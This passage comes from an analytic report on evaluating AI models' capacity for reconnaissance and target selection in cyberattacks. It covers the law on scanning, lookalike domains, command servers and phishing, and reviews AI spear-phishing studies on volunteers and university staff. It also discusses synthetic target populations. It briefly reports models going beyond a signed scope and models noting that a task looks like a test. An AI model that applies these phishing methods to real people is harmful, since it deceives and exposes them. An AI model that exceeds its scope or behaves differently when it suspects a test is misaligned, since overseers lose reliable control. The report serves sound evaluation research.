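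The brand owner can also use a cheaper dispute procedure, which people accept in the registrar's contract when they register a domain under a common ending such as .com. A panel can transfer the domain if the holder has no legitimate interest in it and registered and used it in bad faith. The panel may rule against the holder even if the domain serves a protective purpose. In 2021, the security company Proofpoint lost domains resembling Facebook's and Instagram's that it had been using to train its customers' employees to recognise phishing. It then sued to keep them.

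Since April 2024, domain registrars' contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, have required them to act on solid evidence that a domain is being used for phishing. Registrars can't easily tell a test from an attack. In Britain, Holmes's *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* reports that the draft Crime and Policing Bill contained new powers to suspend domains and network addresses used for crime. The bill has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

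Permission to imitate a brand must come from its owner, so Harrow can approve an imitation of its own address but not of its supplier's. The simplest alternative is to imitate an invented brand. If the whole exercise runs on a closed network, the tester can use any name without registering it publicly, but then the model never faces a real registrar's identity checks or other firms' abuse reports.

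### Running a command server

A command server raises few legal problems if every machine that connects to it belongs to the tester. The model can then rent a server, set it up and control practice machines without taking over anyone else's machines. The hosting company may still object because its terms may ban malicious software, though some hosts make exceptions. Amazon Web Services, for example, asks customers to get approval before running security tests that involve command servers.

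The law applies once an attack server controls someone else's machine or runs on one. Real attackers often take over a stranger's server to make their traffic harder to trace. A tester can't let a model do this, even briefly, without the owner's permission, so a lawful test has to provide a substitute for the stolen server.

The Record reports that British law still makes it a crime to enter attackers' infrastructure, such as their command servers, though security firms elsewhere do so routinely to follow attacks in progress. One British researcher who had entered a criminal's network raised this with a senior police officer, who told him not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

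### Sending a deceptive message

Companies often send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and the police usually don't intervene. Fraud laws in the United States and the UK generally require that the person intended to gain something or cause a loss, and a researcher who only records whether somebody clicks intends neither. Some laws are stricter. California bans asking people online for identifying information while posing as a business without its approval, even if the sender doesn't intend to steal. So a message to Harrow's accountant in the name of a real supplier may need the supplier's agreement as well as the accountant's or Harrow's.

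At American universities, experiments on people usually also need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. Federal rules let a board waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm the participants' rights or welfare. Researchers who use identifiable information have to show that they need it in that form. Where appropriate, they also have to explain any deception afterwards. Approval is easier to get if participants agree beforehand that they may be misled. This gives them a real choice about taking part, but it also makes them more suspicious than an ordinary target would be.

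These federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates, so an AI company testing its own model may not need a board's approval. The rules also often don't cover profiling, because compiling public facts about someone without contacting them often doesn't count as research on a human subject. An American board may therefore have nothing to review, even though the GDPR would apply in full if the person were European.

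| Act | Rules to check first | Who can consent | How to make a test lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile a real person | GDPR; website terms; CFAA for pages behind a login | That person, but not others who appear in the profile | Use volunteers or invented people. Otherwise collect the minimum, with a legal ground and safeguards |
| Scan an organisation's systems | CFAA; Computer Misuse Act | The owner of each system | Get written permission that lists the systems. Low-volume scans without it are defensible in the US and riskier in the UK |
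| Register a lookalike domain | Trademark law; registrar's contract | The brand's owner | Get permission or imitate an invented brand |
| Run a command server | Hosting terms; hacking laws if it controls others' machines | The host and the owner of every connected machine | Connect only the tester's own machines |
| Send a deceptive message | Fraud and anti-phishing laws; research rules; GDPR | The recipient, the employer for a staff exercise, and any real business being impersonated | Use volunteers who know they may be misled, an invented sender and an explanation afterwards |

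### The consent problem

Professional security testers usually get permission through a contract. Harrow's director signs a document that sets the scope, meaning the systems and people the testers are authorised to touch, and the testers stay within it. The director can authorise tests of Harrow's own login page and office computers, but not of the outside firm that looks after the computers or a supplier's mail server. Moulton, for example, was working for the county when he scanned another contractor's machine. Harrow also may not know exactly which systems it owns after buying its smaller competitor.

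An employer also can't authorise a search of the accountant's private email or social media accounts. She could agree to it herself, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. The researchers would do better to recruit her directly and not tell Harrow whether she accepted.

Attackers have no such limits, and a supplier or a private account may be the easiest way into Harrow. A test that rules these out makes reconnaissance less useful than it would be in a real attack. If the model finds that the outside IT firm is the weak point, it has done good reconnaissance but can't act on it. Testers can partly correct for this by giving the model credit for reporting such a route without following it. They also need technical barriers, because a signed scope doesn't prevent a model from going outside it, as some did in tests in 2026.

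In a test of target selection, the tester can't sign a contract with the target company beforehand, because the model hasn't yet chosen one. The tester could ask for permission after the model chooses, but most companies would probably refuse, and the test would continue only with those that agreed.

The alternative is to ask every candidate company for permission first. If the tester writes to 5,000 companies and 1% agree, the model has 50 to choose from. At the rate in the earlier example, where 200 of 10,000 companies were worth attacking, about one of those 50 would be. There might be none, because a company that volunteers for a hacking test probably takes security more seriously than most. The volunteers would also be expecting an attack.

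A tester could instead have the model rank real companies from public information and stop there, without attacking anyone's systems. Facts about a company, unlike facts about its staff, are mostly outside the GDPR. This is probably the most realistic test of target selection possible without asking the targets. The score would still have to come from expert opinion. The test would also produce a ranked list of companies to attack, which the tester would have to keep secret or destroy.

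### Ethics beyond the law

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is the best-known ethical guide for computer security research. It takes the principles of respect for persons, beneficence (weighing harms against benefits) and justice from medical and behavioural research, and adds respect for law and the public interest. It has no legal force. Its main contribution is to ask researchers to consider everyone a study could affect, including people who are not its subjects. If a scan crashed an old machine on Harrow's factory floor, a review board might find that the study had no human subjects, even though it had harmed the workers sent home that day.

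People affected by a study may object to it even if an ethics committee has approved it. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to post more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit discussion group to test whether it could change people's minds. In some cases, a model first guessed a user's age, gender and politics from past posts. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but the group's members had not agreed to it, and the group's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. After members protested and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment combined two of the five acts, profiling strangers and deceiving them, but involved no hacking.

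Publishing a successful test also carries risk. A public benchmark for reconnaissance would include instructions for the model, software that connects it to sources, and a scoring scheme that separates useful findings from useless ones, all of which an attacker could use. A scoring scheme for target selection would be especially useful to an attacker because it would contain criteria for judging which companies make better victims. In the UK, it is an offence to supply something while believing that it is likely to be used for computer misuse, which is another reason to be cautious about releasing the software.

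Testers can publish scores and a general description while keeping the instructions and code private. This secrecy adds to the problem Palmieri and colleagues found in open-source research, where nobody can compare results from private tasks. Sharing the full test with a few approved laboratories is a reasonable compromise, though it favours large institutions. The harm from full publication depends on what attackers already have, so there is little reason to keep a method secret if any competent user could work it out in an afternoon.

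### How much the law really prevents

Few of the five acts are illegal in every form. It is clearly illegal to get past strangers' passwords, take over their servers, or trick them out of money or account details. The law is less clear on copying public pages against a site's terms, registering a lookalike domain for research, and scanning British systems. Much of the rest is legal if a team collects consent forms, keeps GDPR records and waits months for a review board, though this can use up a small team's budget.

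Researchers may overestimate the legal danger. The Justice Department's policy put its long-standing informal position in writing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. Commercial services scan the internet continuously, sales teams compile profiles of finance staff, and companies send their employees fake phishing emails every month. Campaigners told the UK Parliament that 71% of threat intelligence researchers surveyed in 2023 worried about accidentally breaking the Computer Misuse Act, but that figure doesn't measure how often anyone is prosecuted.

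However, a researcher can suffer a good deal without being convicted. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police visited Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, at home after his work was wrongly linked to WannaCry, a destructive malware outbreak in 2017. Researchers also told The Record that they can't rely on a police officer's reassurance to get insurance or instruct colleagues. Some British firms therefore move sensitive work to countries with clearer laws, which suggests that the obstacle is mostly expense, at least for firms with foreign offices.

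The argument is convincing for reading public pages and for ordinary scans in the United States, and a laboratory that avoids even these because of the CFAA is probably being too cautious. The argument is much weaker for a test in which a model chooses a stranger as its target and then acts on that choice, because the problem is that the stranger hasn't consented, which more lenient prosecution wouldn't change.

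## Experiments on consenting people

Researchers have let AI gather information about real people mainly in studies of phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to get someone to click a link or give something away. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Using volunteers avoids most of the consent problem, but these studies can't test target selection because the researchers recruit everyone before the AI starts work. Researchers usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who follow a link to a harmless page.

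### An early test on 101 volunteers

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Recruits gave their affiliation and field of work, which the team said it would use to send them targeted marketing emails. The team did not mention phishing or tracking clicks. A review board had approved the study, and the team explained the deception afterwards.

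The team divided the recruits at random into four groups. The control group got a spam email advertising a research workshop. The team had toned down the email until email providers stopped blocking it. A human expert wrote the second group's email, an invitation to work as a research assistant. For the other two groups, an AI agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, typically stopped after two to five sources, and wrote a profile that could include interests, recent projects and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, turned each profile into an email. One of these groups received the emails unedited. For the other, a researcher could correct the profile or the email text. The models never refused to do the research, though most declined when asked outright for a phishing email.

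| Group | Research on each recipient | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | None | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Automated | AI profile | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated with human help | AI profile, checked by a researcher | 14 of 25 | 56% |

(The counts are the ones that fit the paper's unrounded percentages.)

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed on par with the human expert's. With groups this small, the data are compatible with either being better by more than 25 percentage points. In 11 of the expert's 24 emails, the link mistakenly ran to the end of the message instead of covering a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the correct version. The difference may be chance, but if the long link attracted attention, the expert's 54% click rate is too high.

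The expert wrote one email for the whole group, knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers. It did as well as the emails based on individual research, so the click rates give no sign that the profiles helped. Comparing the AI's emails with the control group's can't show whether they did, because the control email differed in nearly every way, including by asking for $320. The recipients' comments offer weak evidence in favour of the profiles. When the team asked why they had trusted or distrusted the email, about 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups mentioned the personalisation, compared with about 20% in the expert's group. People evidently noticed the research, though they might have clicked without it.

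All four rates probably understate how persuasive the emails were to people who read them. Only 60 of the 101 recruits claimed the reward or clicked within a week, and some of the others may not have read the emails.

### How accurate the profiles were

Heiding and colleagues also scored the profiles separately from the clicks, and these scores are the study's most direct evidence on reconnaissance. They judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% were about the right person but had little detail, and 4% were about somebody else. The AI profiled only the 51 people in its two groups, so these percentages represent about 45, four and two people. The researchers did the scoring themselves. They gave each profile a single grade, so there is no error rate for individual facts, and a profile with one outdated job title might still have received the top grade.

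The recruits were also easy to research. They had told the team their field and where they worked or studied, and the team gave this to the AI, which helped it find the right person even when the name was common. This is partly realistic, since a criminal looking into the accountant at Harrow Pumps would also know her employer. But students and researchers tend to have public pages about their work because it helps their careers, while an accountant at a pump maker may have almost nothing online.

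In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, working mainly from TU Berlin, looked for public information linked to the email addresses of all 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, another German university. They found some for 4,010 people, or 52%. The rest included many of the people a volunteer study at a university is likely to miss, presumably among them technical and administrative staff. The researchers give no accuracy rate for the profiles their system wrote, but they mention that it sometimes blended people with similar names.

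Accuracy also depends on the type of fact. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a system by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which several AI agents collected personal details from the web. The email addresses they collected were 95.9% accurate and the phone numbers 71.4%. Both are easy to check, unlike a judgement about what someone cares about or whom they trust.

None of these figures comes from a current model. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and a newer model with better search would probably make fewer mistakes about the same recruits, but it still couldn't find much about those with little public information.

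### How much time AI saves

To estimate the time saved, the Heiding team researched four targets by hand, trying to collect as much as the AI usually did. This took 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person on average, and writing the email took another ten minutes. When the AI did the work and a researcher checked and corrected it, the human part took 2 minutes and 41 seconds, a saving of about 92%. Without the check, the cost was about four cents per email and no human time. (The paper also feeds time estimates into a model of phishing profits.)

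Four targets are too few for a reliable average, and 23 minutes may be longer than necessary. At TU Braunschweig, a senior researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 employees, spending at most five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and these emails got the highest click rate in that study. AI therefore saves between five and 23 minutes of research per person, depending on how thorough the human would have been. For the 3,310 employees to whom Czybik and colleagues assigned AI-personalised emails, that adds up to between about 280 and 1,300 hours. Their system ran on a single graphics processor and produced both the profile and the email in about 45 seconds per person, at a cost of roughly three cents each.

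### A whole university's staff

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment on TU Braunschweig employees as part of the university's mandatory phishing awareness training, so the employees did not consent and could not opt out. Neither institution has a review board, but the data protection officers of both approved the study, as did the university's administration and its elected staff council. Employees received a general warning a week before the first phishing emails and an explanation after the last ones. The researchers read every email before it went out, removed four, and recorded clicks anonymously. They argue that the added risk was small because the employees would have received generic phishing emails anyway.

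This arrangement covers people who would never sign up for a study, but everyone had just been warned about phishing, which probably lowered the click rates.

For each of the 3,310 people, the system started from an email address, read up to five web pages, wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a prepared list, and composed a message. Most of these messages were about university matters such as conferences and collaborations. The researchers used small models that run on their own hardware, partly because the university's privacy rules required it. The 100 employees who got hand-written emails also had public information online. The other employees received a generic email, either a fake password reset written by a person or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

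| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | With public information | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | With public information | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, both versions | With public information | 32 of 547 | 5.9% |
| Generic, both versions | Without public information | 112 of 3,106 | 3.6% |

These rates are shares of the emails delivered. The paper gives 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, which is the share of emails sent.

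In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI-personalised emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones among people with public information, whom the researchers assigned at random. Only 32 people in that group clicked on the generic emails, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. The factor was 1.5 compared with the survey invitation and 2.1 compared with the password reset. The researchers report that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74, but this overestimates the effect of AI. They counted the hand-written emails as part of the personalised group, and without them the factor is 2.6. More importantly, they compared people who have public information with a generic group made up mostly of people who don't. People without public information clicked less even on identical emails, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive.

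So personalisation by AI probably did help, but it less than doubled the click rate in the fairest comparison.

### When more information didn't help

The researchers also divided the people with public information by the length of their AI-written profiles, into three groups of about equal size. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest, although the researchers had expected longer profiles to produce more convincing emails.

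People with short and long profiles clicked on the generic emails at about the same rate, 5.5%, which suggests that the difference is not explained by people with long profiles being warier. Personalisation seems to have roughly doubled the click rate for people with short profiles and barely changed it for people with long ones. This comparison is rough because the generic groups are small, with ten clicks each.

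Czybik and colleagues suggest that the AI used short profiles more directly and paraphrased long ones until the specific details disappeared. Their measurements only weakly support this. The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 0.17 for long profiles and 0.18 for the others, a difference too small to explain why the click rate was half as high for long profiles. Perhaps the people with long profiles were mostly established academics, who get conference invitations every week and ignore them, but the anonymous click data can't confirm this guess.

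The information itself seems to have been good enough. The researcher who wrote emails by hand had the same kind of material as the AI, five websites per person, and used the same sender identities, but got more than twice the click rate. With only 99 emails delivered, the researcher's true rate could be between about 17% and 34%, which is still well above the AI's. The researcher may have been better at picking the one fact worth mentioning or better at writing emails, but the experiment doesn't show which. Czybik and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, and it wrote better profiles than their small models did.

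This result also makes it hard to generalise the 2024 finding that AI matched human experts. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation techniques got up to 79%. The AI was behind in that study, level in the next and well behind at TU Braunschweig. The studies used different models, but they also compared them with different kinds of human work. The expert who tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one email for everybody, whereas the researcher at TU Braunschweig studied each person for five minutes.

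### Separating the research from the message

Click rates depend on both the research about the target and the message itself. The message alone can make a very large difference. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates were sent imitation phishing emails in eight versions. The average click rate was 13.3%, but a version that threatened students' course registration got 37.3%. That gap is bigger than the one between AI-personalised and generic emails at TU Braunschweig, and writing the threatening version required knowing only that the recipients were students.

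Some studies of AI phishing test only the message. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older people in California who had agreed to take part in a study on email behaviour. Twelve (11%) clicked on at least one. The emails came from templates that greeted recipients by name, and the paper describes no research on individuals. The result is evidence that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but it isn't evidence about reconnaissance. It also doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive, since no younger group got the same emails. The 11% isn't comparable with the 54% from the 2024 study, which had different recruits and sent each of them a single email.

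Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, concentrated instead on researching the targets. They drew 200 public Instagram accounts at random, collected 3,268 posts and had five AI models write nearly 18,000 emails based on what the posts revealed. They sent none of the emails, because deceiving the account holders would have been unethical. Instead, 70 people recruited online rated screenshots of emails on a five-point scale of suspiciousness. Half saw AI-written emails, half saw real phishing emails from an industry collection, and everyone also saw genuine business emails. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

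The raters were strangers to the account holders, so they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether it was correct. This is a serious weakness because most of the details in the emails were invented. A typical profile contained eight or nine details, such as names, places and organisations. The emails contained between 17 and 50, of which only one or two came from the person's own posts. An account holder would immediately notice an invented friend or event that a stranger has no reason to doubt. The comparison was also fairly easy. The genuine emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and the raters who saw the AI-written emails rated the Enron emails 3.11, more suspicious than the phishing.

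Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, come closest to separating the two. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, job, responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a short description of a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails to each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level included only the workplace. The second added the name and job title, the third the person's responsibilities, and the fourth the colleague and the project. Every participant rated emails from all four levels, so differences between people can't explain the results, and the same model wrote every email.

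Each additional level raised the average convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and increased the odds that a participant would say they'd open the link by 28%. Going from the first level to the fourth adds about seven points and roughly doubles the odds. If 20% of people would open the link in an email that mentions only their workplace, about 34% would do so with all the details. The effect is moderate and similar in size to the one at TU Braunschweig, although the two studies measure different things. Participants knew that every email was phishing, and they reported what they would do without a real link to click.

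The separation is also incomplete. GPT-4o chose the scenario, tone and sender each time, so part of the effect may come from how it changed these when it had more information. For instance, emails from a named person who mentioned the participant's colleague got higher ratings than emails from a department, but Francia and colleagues noticed this afterwards and hadn't designed the study to test it.

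Participants wrote that details matching their daily work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. This may explain why more information helped here but not at TU Braunschweig. Francia and colleagues gave the model a few correct facts that the participants had supplied themselves. Czybik and colleagues gave theirs several web pages, and it had to work out what was relevant and current. If this explanation is right, the hard part of reconnaissance for those small models was choosing among facts, and collecting more of them made little difference. No study here has tested this directly. A direct test would need one writer and the same recipients, with profiles from an AI, profiles from a person and no profiles.

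### Who chose the recipients

The AI did not choose whom to write to in any of these experiments. Heiding and colleagues recruited people with flyers at universities, Heiding and Lermen recruited through two organisations for older people, and Czybik and colleagues used an entire university. The AI made much smaller choices later, such as which pages to read or which sender to use. It never had to decide whether a person was worth the effort.

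The researchers also provided the attack infrastructure. At TU Braunschweig, the emails came from a commercial training platform, and the university put the platform's server on the spam filter's allowlist. When the researchers tested the filter on the emails, it flagged only one of 3,949. This shows that the text alone rarely triggered the filter, but not that an AI could set up a sender that keeps working. In the 2024 study, recipients found the sender suspicious more often than any other feature, so poor infrastructure can make an email fail even if the target was well researched.

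A test of target selection could build on the finding from TU Braunschweig that click rates differed between groups of employees, even for identical emails. An attacker's choice of recipients therefore affects the outcome. A model could divide the staff in advance into likely and unlikely clickers, and the researchers could compare the two groups' click rates without recording who clicked. This would provide a ground truth, which target selection usually lacks, and the training would have taken place anyway. But it would measure only a small part of the skill. The employee most likely to click is often not the one who can approve a payment, and the model would still be choosing among the staff of an organisation that somebody else had picked.

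## Simulated people and organisations as targets

A tester who can't get consent from real people and companies can use a synthetic target population, a set of invented people or organisations with invented public traces that stands in for real victims. A model can profile the people and compare the organisations without harming anyone, and the tester knows the correct answers because they wrote them. Nobody seems to have published a test of target selection on such a population, but researchers have built most of the parts for other purposes.

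### How to build one

*ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) invents people one household at a time to keep their details consistent. Drawing each detail at random would soon produce implausible people, such as 19-year-olds with doctorates. The program picks a type of household, such as a couple with an adult son, and gives each member an age, which then limits their education, marital status and job. It links relatives and colleagues to each other, then works backwards from each person's current job and address to earlier ones. The resulting dataset contains 100,000 invented adults in eight countries, with 52,491 employers and 709,228 dated events such as moves and job changes.

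A simulated organisation needs connected records too. The business benchmark *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has five invented organisations, including a bank and an insurer. Every customer and employee is fictional, but the relations between records come from private real records, so an order still leads to a customer, a payment and a support history. In a simulated Harrow Pumps, the supplier on an invoice would need its own website, which would have to name the right salesperson.

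The tester then spreads these facts across a set of websites and a search engine that run only on the tester's machines. *MyPCBench* (2026) has 17 working imitations of consumer websites, all filled with the records of one invented person. *SentinelBench* (2026) includes 100 invented people across ten simulated applications and keeps each person's identity consistent between them. Both test AI assistants on ordinary tasks, but a test of an attacker's research could use the same kind of setting.

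The designer writes the facts before the pages, to have a ground truth. For *FictionalQA* (2025), a language model wrote a sheet of invented facts for each of 100 story ideas, turned each sheet into 15 documents in different styles, and wrote questions that nobody could answer from knowledge of the real world. *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates a new world of families, friends, jobs and hobbies on demand, with questions and answers. A tester can use a new world for each model, so no model can have memorised the answers.

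Decoys make the search harder. Selvam and Ghosh's population has 1,038 repeated combinations of name and city of birth, as well as relatives who share a surname and an address. Because every job change has a date, a tester can write a staff page as it stood last year and know which lines are now wrong.

Invented details also must not match those of real people. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents in companies, uses account numbers that fail the standard validity check and domains that were unregistered when its designers wrote it, though someone could register them later. Selvam and Ghosh use email addresses under a reserved ending that nobody can register. They also compared their invented people with 683,897 notable real people and found 342 possible matches on name and either birth year or birthplace. At the filter's intended error rate, only about 20 of those would be false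 alarms. They didn't check for matches with ordinary people because no suitable register exists and building one would threaten privacy.

### What researchers have used invented targets for

Heiding and colleagues, who emailed 101 volunteers, also had an AI write long profiles of 50 invented targets. Five models each wrote one phishing email per profile, and the team used the 250 emails to test whether AI could detect phishing. The five models received finished profiles, so this part of the study didn't test reconnaissance.

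SynthPAI is a synthetic dataset from 2024 for studying how well models infer personal attributes, such as someone's job, from text. This kind of inference is part of reconnaissance, but SynthPAI doesn't require the model to find the text or decide whether it is about the right person.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud and cybercrime, expanded to 440 with variations. The model works with imitation tools for activities such as searching the web and sending email. Some of these tools return the same short list whenever the query contains an expected word. The model gets partial credit for the steps it completes. The benchmark mainly tests whether models refuse, and the team acknowledges that imitation tools make the tasks easier and less realistic. A high score is evidence that a model will go along with a malicious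 request, but only weak evidence that it could carry one out against a real company.

Cyber ranges often have simulated employees. The best-known software for this is probably GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *GHOSTS NPC Framework* describes simulated users that browse, write documents and send emails on a schedule, for training and exercises. The university also provides a mock social network and a server that makes up web content on request. GHOSTS wasn't designed to score how well an outsider researches the simulated staff. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes a newer simulator, inspired by GHOSTS, that produces traffic for training defensive AI.

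*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) comes much closer to open-source research. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the 15,476 articles on its 77 websites, of which 43% were unreliable by design. The model being tested gets a question and almost unlimited use of a search tool that returns ten results at a time. Several independent articles support each true claim, and no single article contains the whole answer. Shah and Ozgur removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587.

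They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 hardly looked further, using its tools 6.6 times per question on average, compared with 6.5 without the false article. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, though this was a small group working in only one of the four invented worlds. Both models are old and their scores are out of date, but the method would suit a test on Harrow. The tester could plant one false page about who approves payments and measure how often the false information appears in the model's profile.

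Selvam and Ghosh's pilot test, MatchDesk, examines whether models mistake one person for another, which also happened in the experiments on real people. The model reads an invented customer's file and an alert about a person who may be that customer. It answers that they match, that they don't, or that a human should decide. Three models each judged 540 pairs.

| Result | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K2.6 |
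|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clear non-matches | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on clear matches | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claimed a match without enough evidence | 7.5% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Passed a decidable case to a human | 80% | 37.5% | 0% |

All three models look excellent on the clear cases. When the file contained too little evidence, Kimi K2.6 declared a match in 61 of 160 cases. GPT-5.4 made that mistake much less often, but it also declined to decide 32 of 40 cases that it could have decided despite an incomplete history. Testing only clear cases would have missed this difference. In reconnaissance, the first error might attach a stranger's details to Harrow's accountant, while the second might leave half her profile blank.

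### Scoring a shortlist

In an invented example, a tester scores target selection on a synthetic population of 1,000 organisations, 20 of which meet the attacker's criteria. The model searches the closed web and shortlists 40 organisations, including 12 of the 20.

| | Meets the criteria | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Passed over | 8 | 952 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

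Precision is the share of shortlisted organisations that are suitable, here 12 of 40, or 30%. Recall is the share of all suitable organisations that the model found, here 12 of 20, or 60%. About 2% of the population is suitable, so a random draw would have a precision of about 2%. The model's precision is about 15 times as high.

A pass or fail mark would hide all of this. If a model passes by naming at least one suitable organisation, 40 names drawn at random would pass about 56% of the time. If it has to find all 20, this model fails along with one that found none. The share of organisations judged correctly is also a poor measure, because this model scores 96.4% (964 of 1,000), while a model that shortlisted none would score 98%.

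Models can also differ in how they balance precision and recall. Suppose another model shortlists only eight organisations and six are right. Its precision is 75% and its recall 30%. An attacker's choice between the two lists would depend on how damaging each wrong choice is. To compare models fairly, a tester can fix one measure and report the other. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) does this for a related task, linking pseudonymous accounts that belong to the same person. Its best result is 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with nearly 0% recall for the best method without language models. One of its tests splits a single user's real posting history into two profiles for the system to match, so the correct match is known.

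The 60% recall in the invented example rests on only 20 suitable organisations, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Narrowing it with real companies would take much more expert labour, but a program can generate another 1,000 invented organisations with little extra work.

The test measures how well the model can search and check facts if the tester gives it the criteria for a good victim. If the model has to work out the criteria itself, its score reflects how far it agrees with the tester, who may be wrong. Neither version shows that an attack on the 12 organisations would succeed.

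### Too tidy and too sparse

Selvam and Ghosh checked 90,000 of their invented people, from the five countries with the best reference data, and all passed the consistency rules. This shows only that the program follows its own rules. They also compared the population with public statistics on age, education and marital status. For each country, they wanted the largest gap in each comparison to average no more than seven percentage points, but the averages were between 7.4 and 8.9. They didn't check whether combinations of characteristics, such as being a divorced graduate, were realistically common.

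Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that real-world data are too fragmented to reconstruct complete, realistic people. Designers have to fill the gaps with assumptions, some of them very simple. In PhantomWiki, for example, every job on the list is equally likely. Language models don't reliably fill the gaps well. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried having models write the tasks for AgentHarm, but found the results unrealistic and wrote all the tasks by hand. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that their generated articles may be more uniform in style than the live web.

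Invented populations can also contain too much information about people and too little about everything else. Everyone in SentinelBench has a profile for all ten applications, whereas researchers could find no public information about nearly half the staff at TU Braunschweig. 15,476 articles are far fewer than the irrelevant pages that a search about Harrow would return on the real web. Both errors probably make reconnaissance look easier than it is. Uniform writing could make it look harder, because it removes clues that help a reader recognise an unreliable site.

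### If the model suspects a test

The precautions that protect real people can reveal that a population is invented. For example, an email address with a reserved ending or an account number that can't be valid is good evidence to a model that it is in a test.

Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025), in *PHASE*, measured how easily simulated users can be recognised from their network traffic. They trained a classifier on records from a university network until it could tell people's computers from devices such as printers and servers with over 90% accuracy. They then ran a widely used simulated user in its default settings on 14 machines. Its average score was between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on the classifier's training data. A score of 0.5 or more counts as human-like. The difference is therefore detectable, but an attacking model might not notice it without the whole day's traffic and task-specific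 training that the classifier had.

AI developers have reported that models sometimes write, in their reasoning before acting, that a task looks like a test. The effect on reconnaissance is hard to predict. A model might refuse less because it believes nobody can be harmed, or act more cautiously because it expects someone to read the transcript. It might also assume that the simulated population contains a planted answer and keep looking for it when a real attacker would have moved on to another company.

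A tester can measure part of this effect by telling the model in half the runs that every person and company is invented. If the results hardly change, suspicion probably matters little for that model and task. If they change a lot, the ordinary runs are hard to interpret, because suspicion may already have affected some of them. Testers can also reduce suspicion by removing obvious signs that the targets are invented, but this is safe only on a network with no outside connection, where a realistic address can't lead to a real person.

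### Language models as victims

A test that covers the deceptive message as well as the research on the target needs someone to receive the message. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) simulates the victim with a language model, partly because experiments on people are slow and expensive. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), one model plays victims with different personality traits, and another tries to extract information from them over a whole conversation. Such simulations are useful for generating examples to train detectors, but they can estimate how many real people would give in only if the simulated victims respond as people do.

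*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with the human participants in 15 published studies, using 30 tests made from those studies. Each of the twelve models tested averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale where 100 is meant to be a perfect match, and newer and larger models weren't reliably better.

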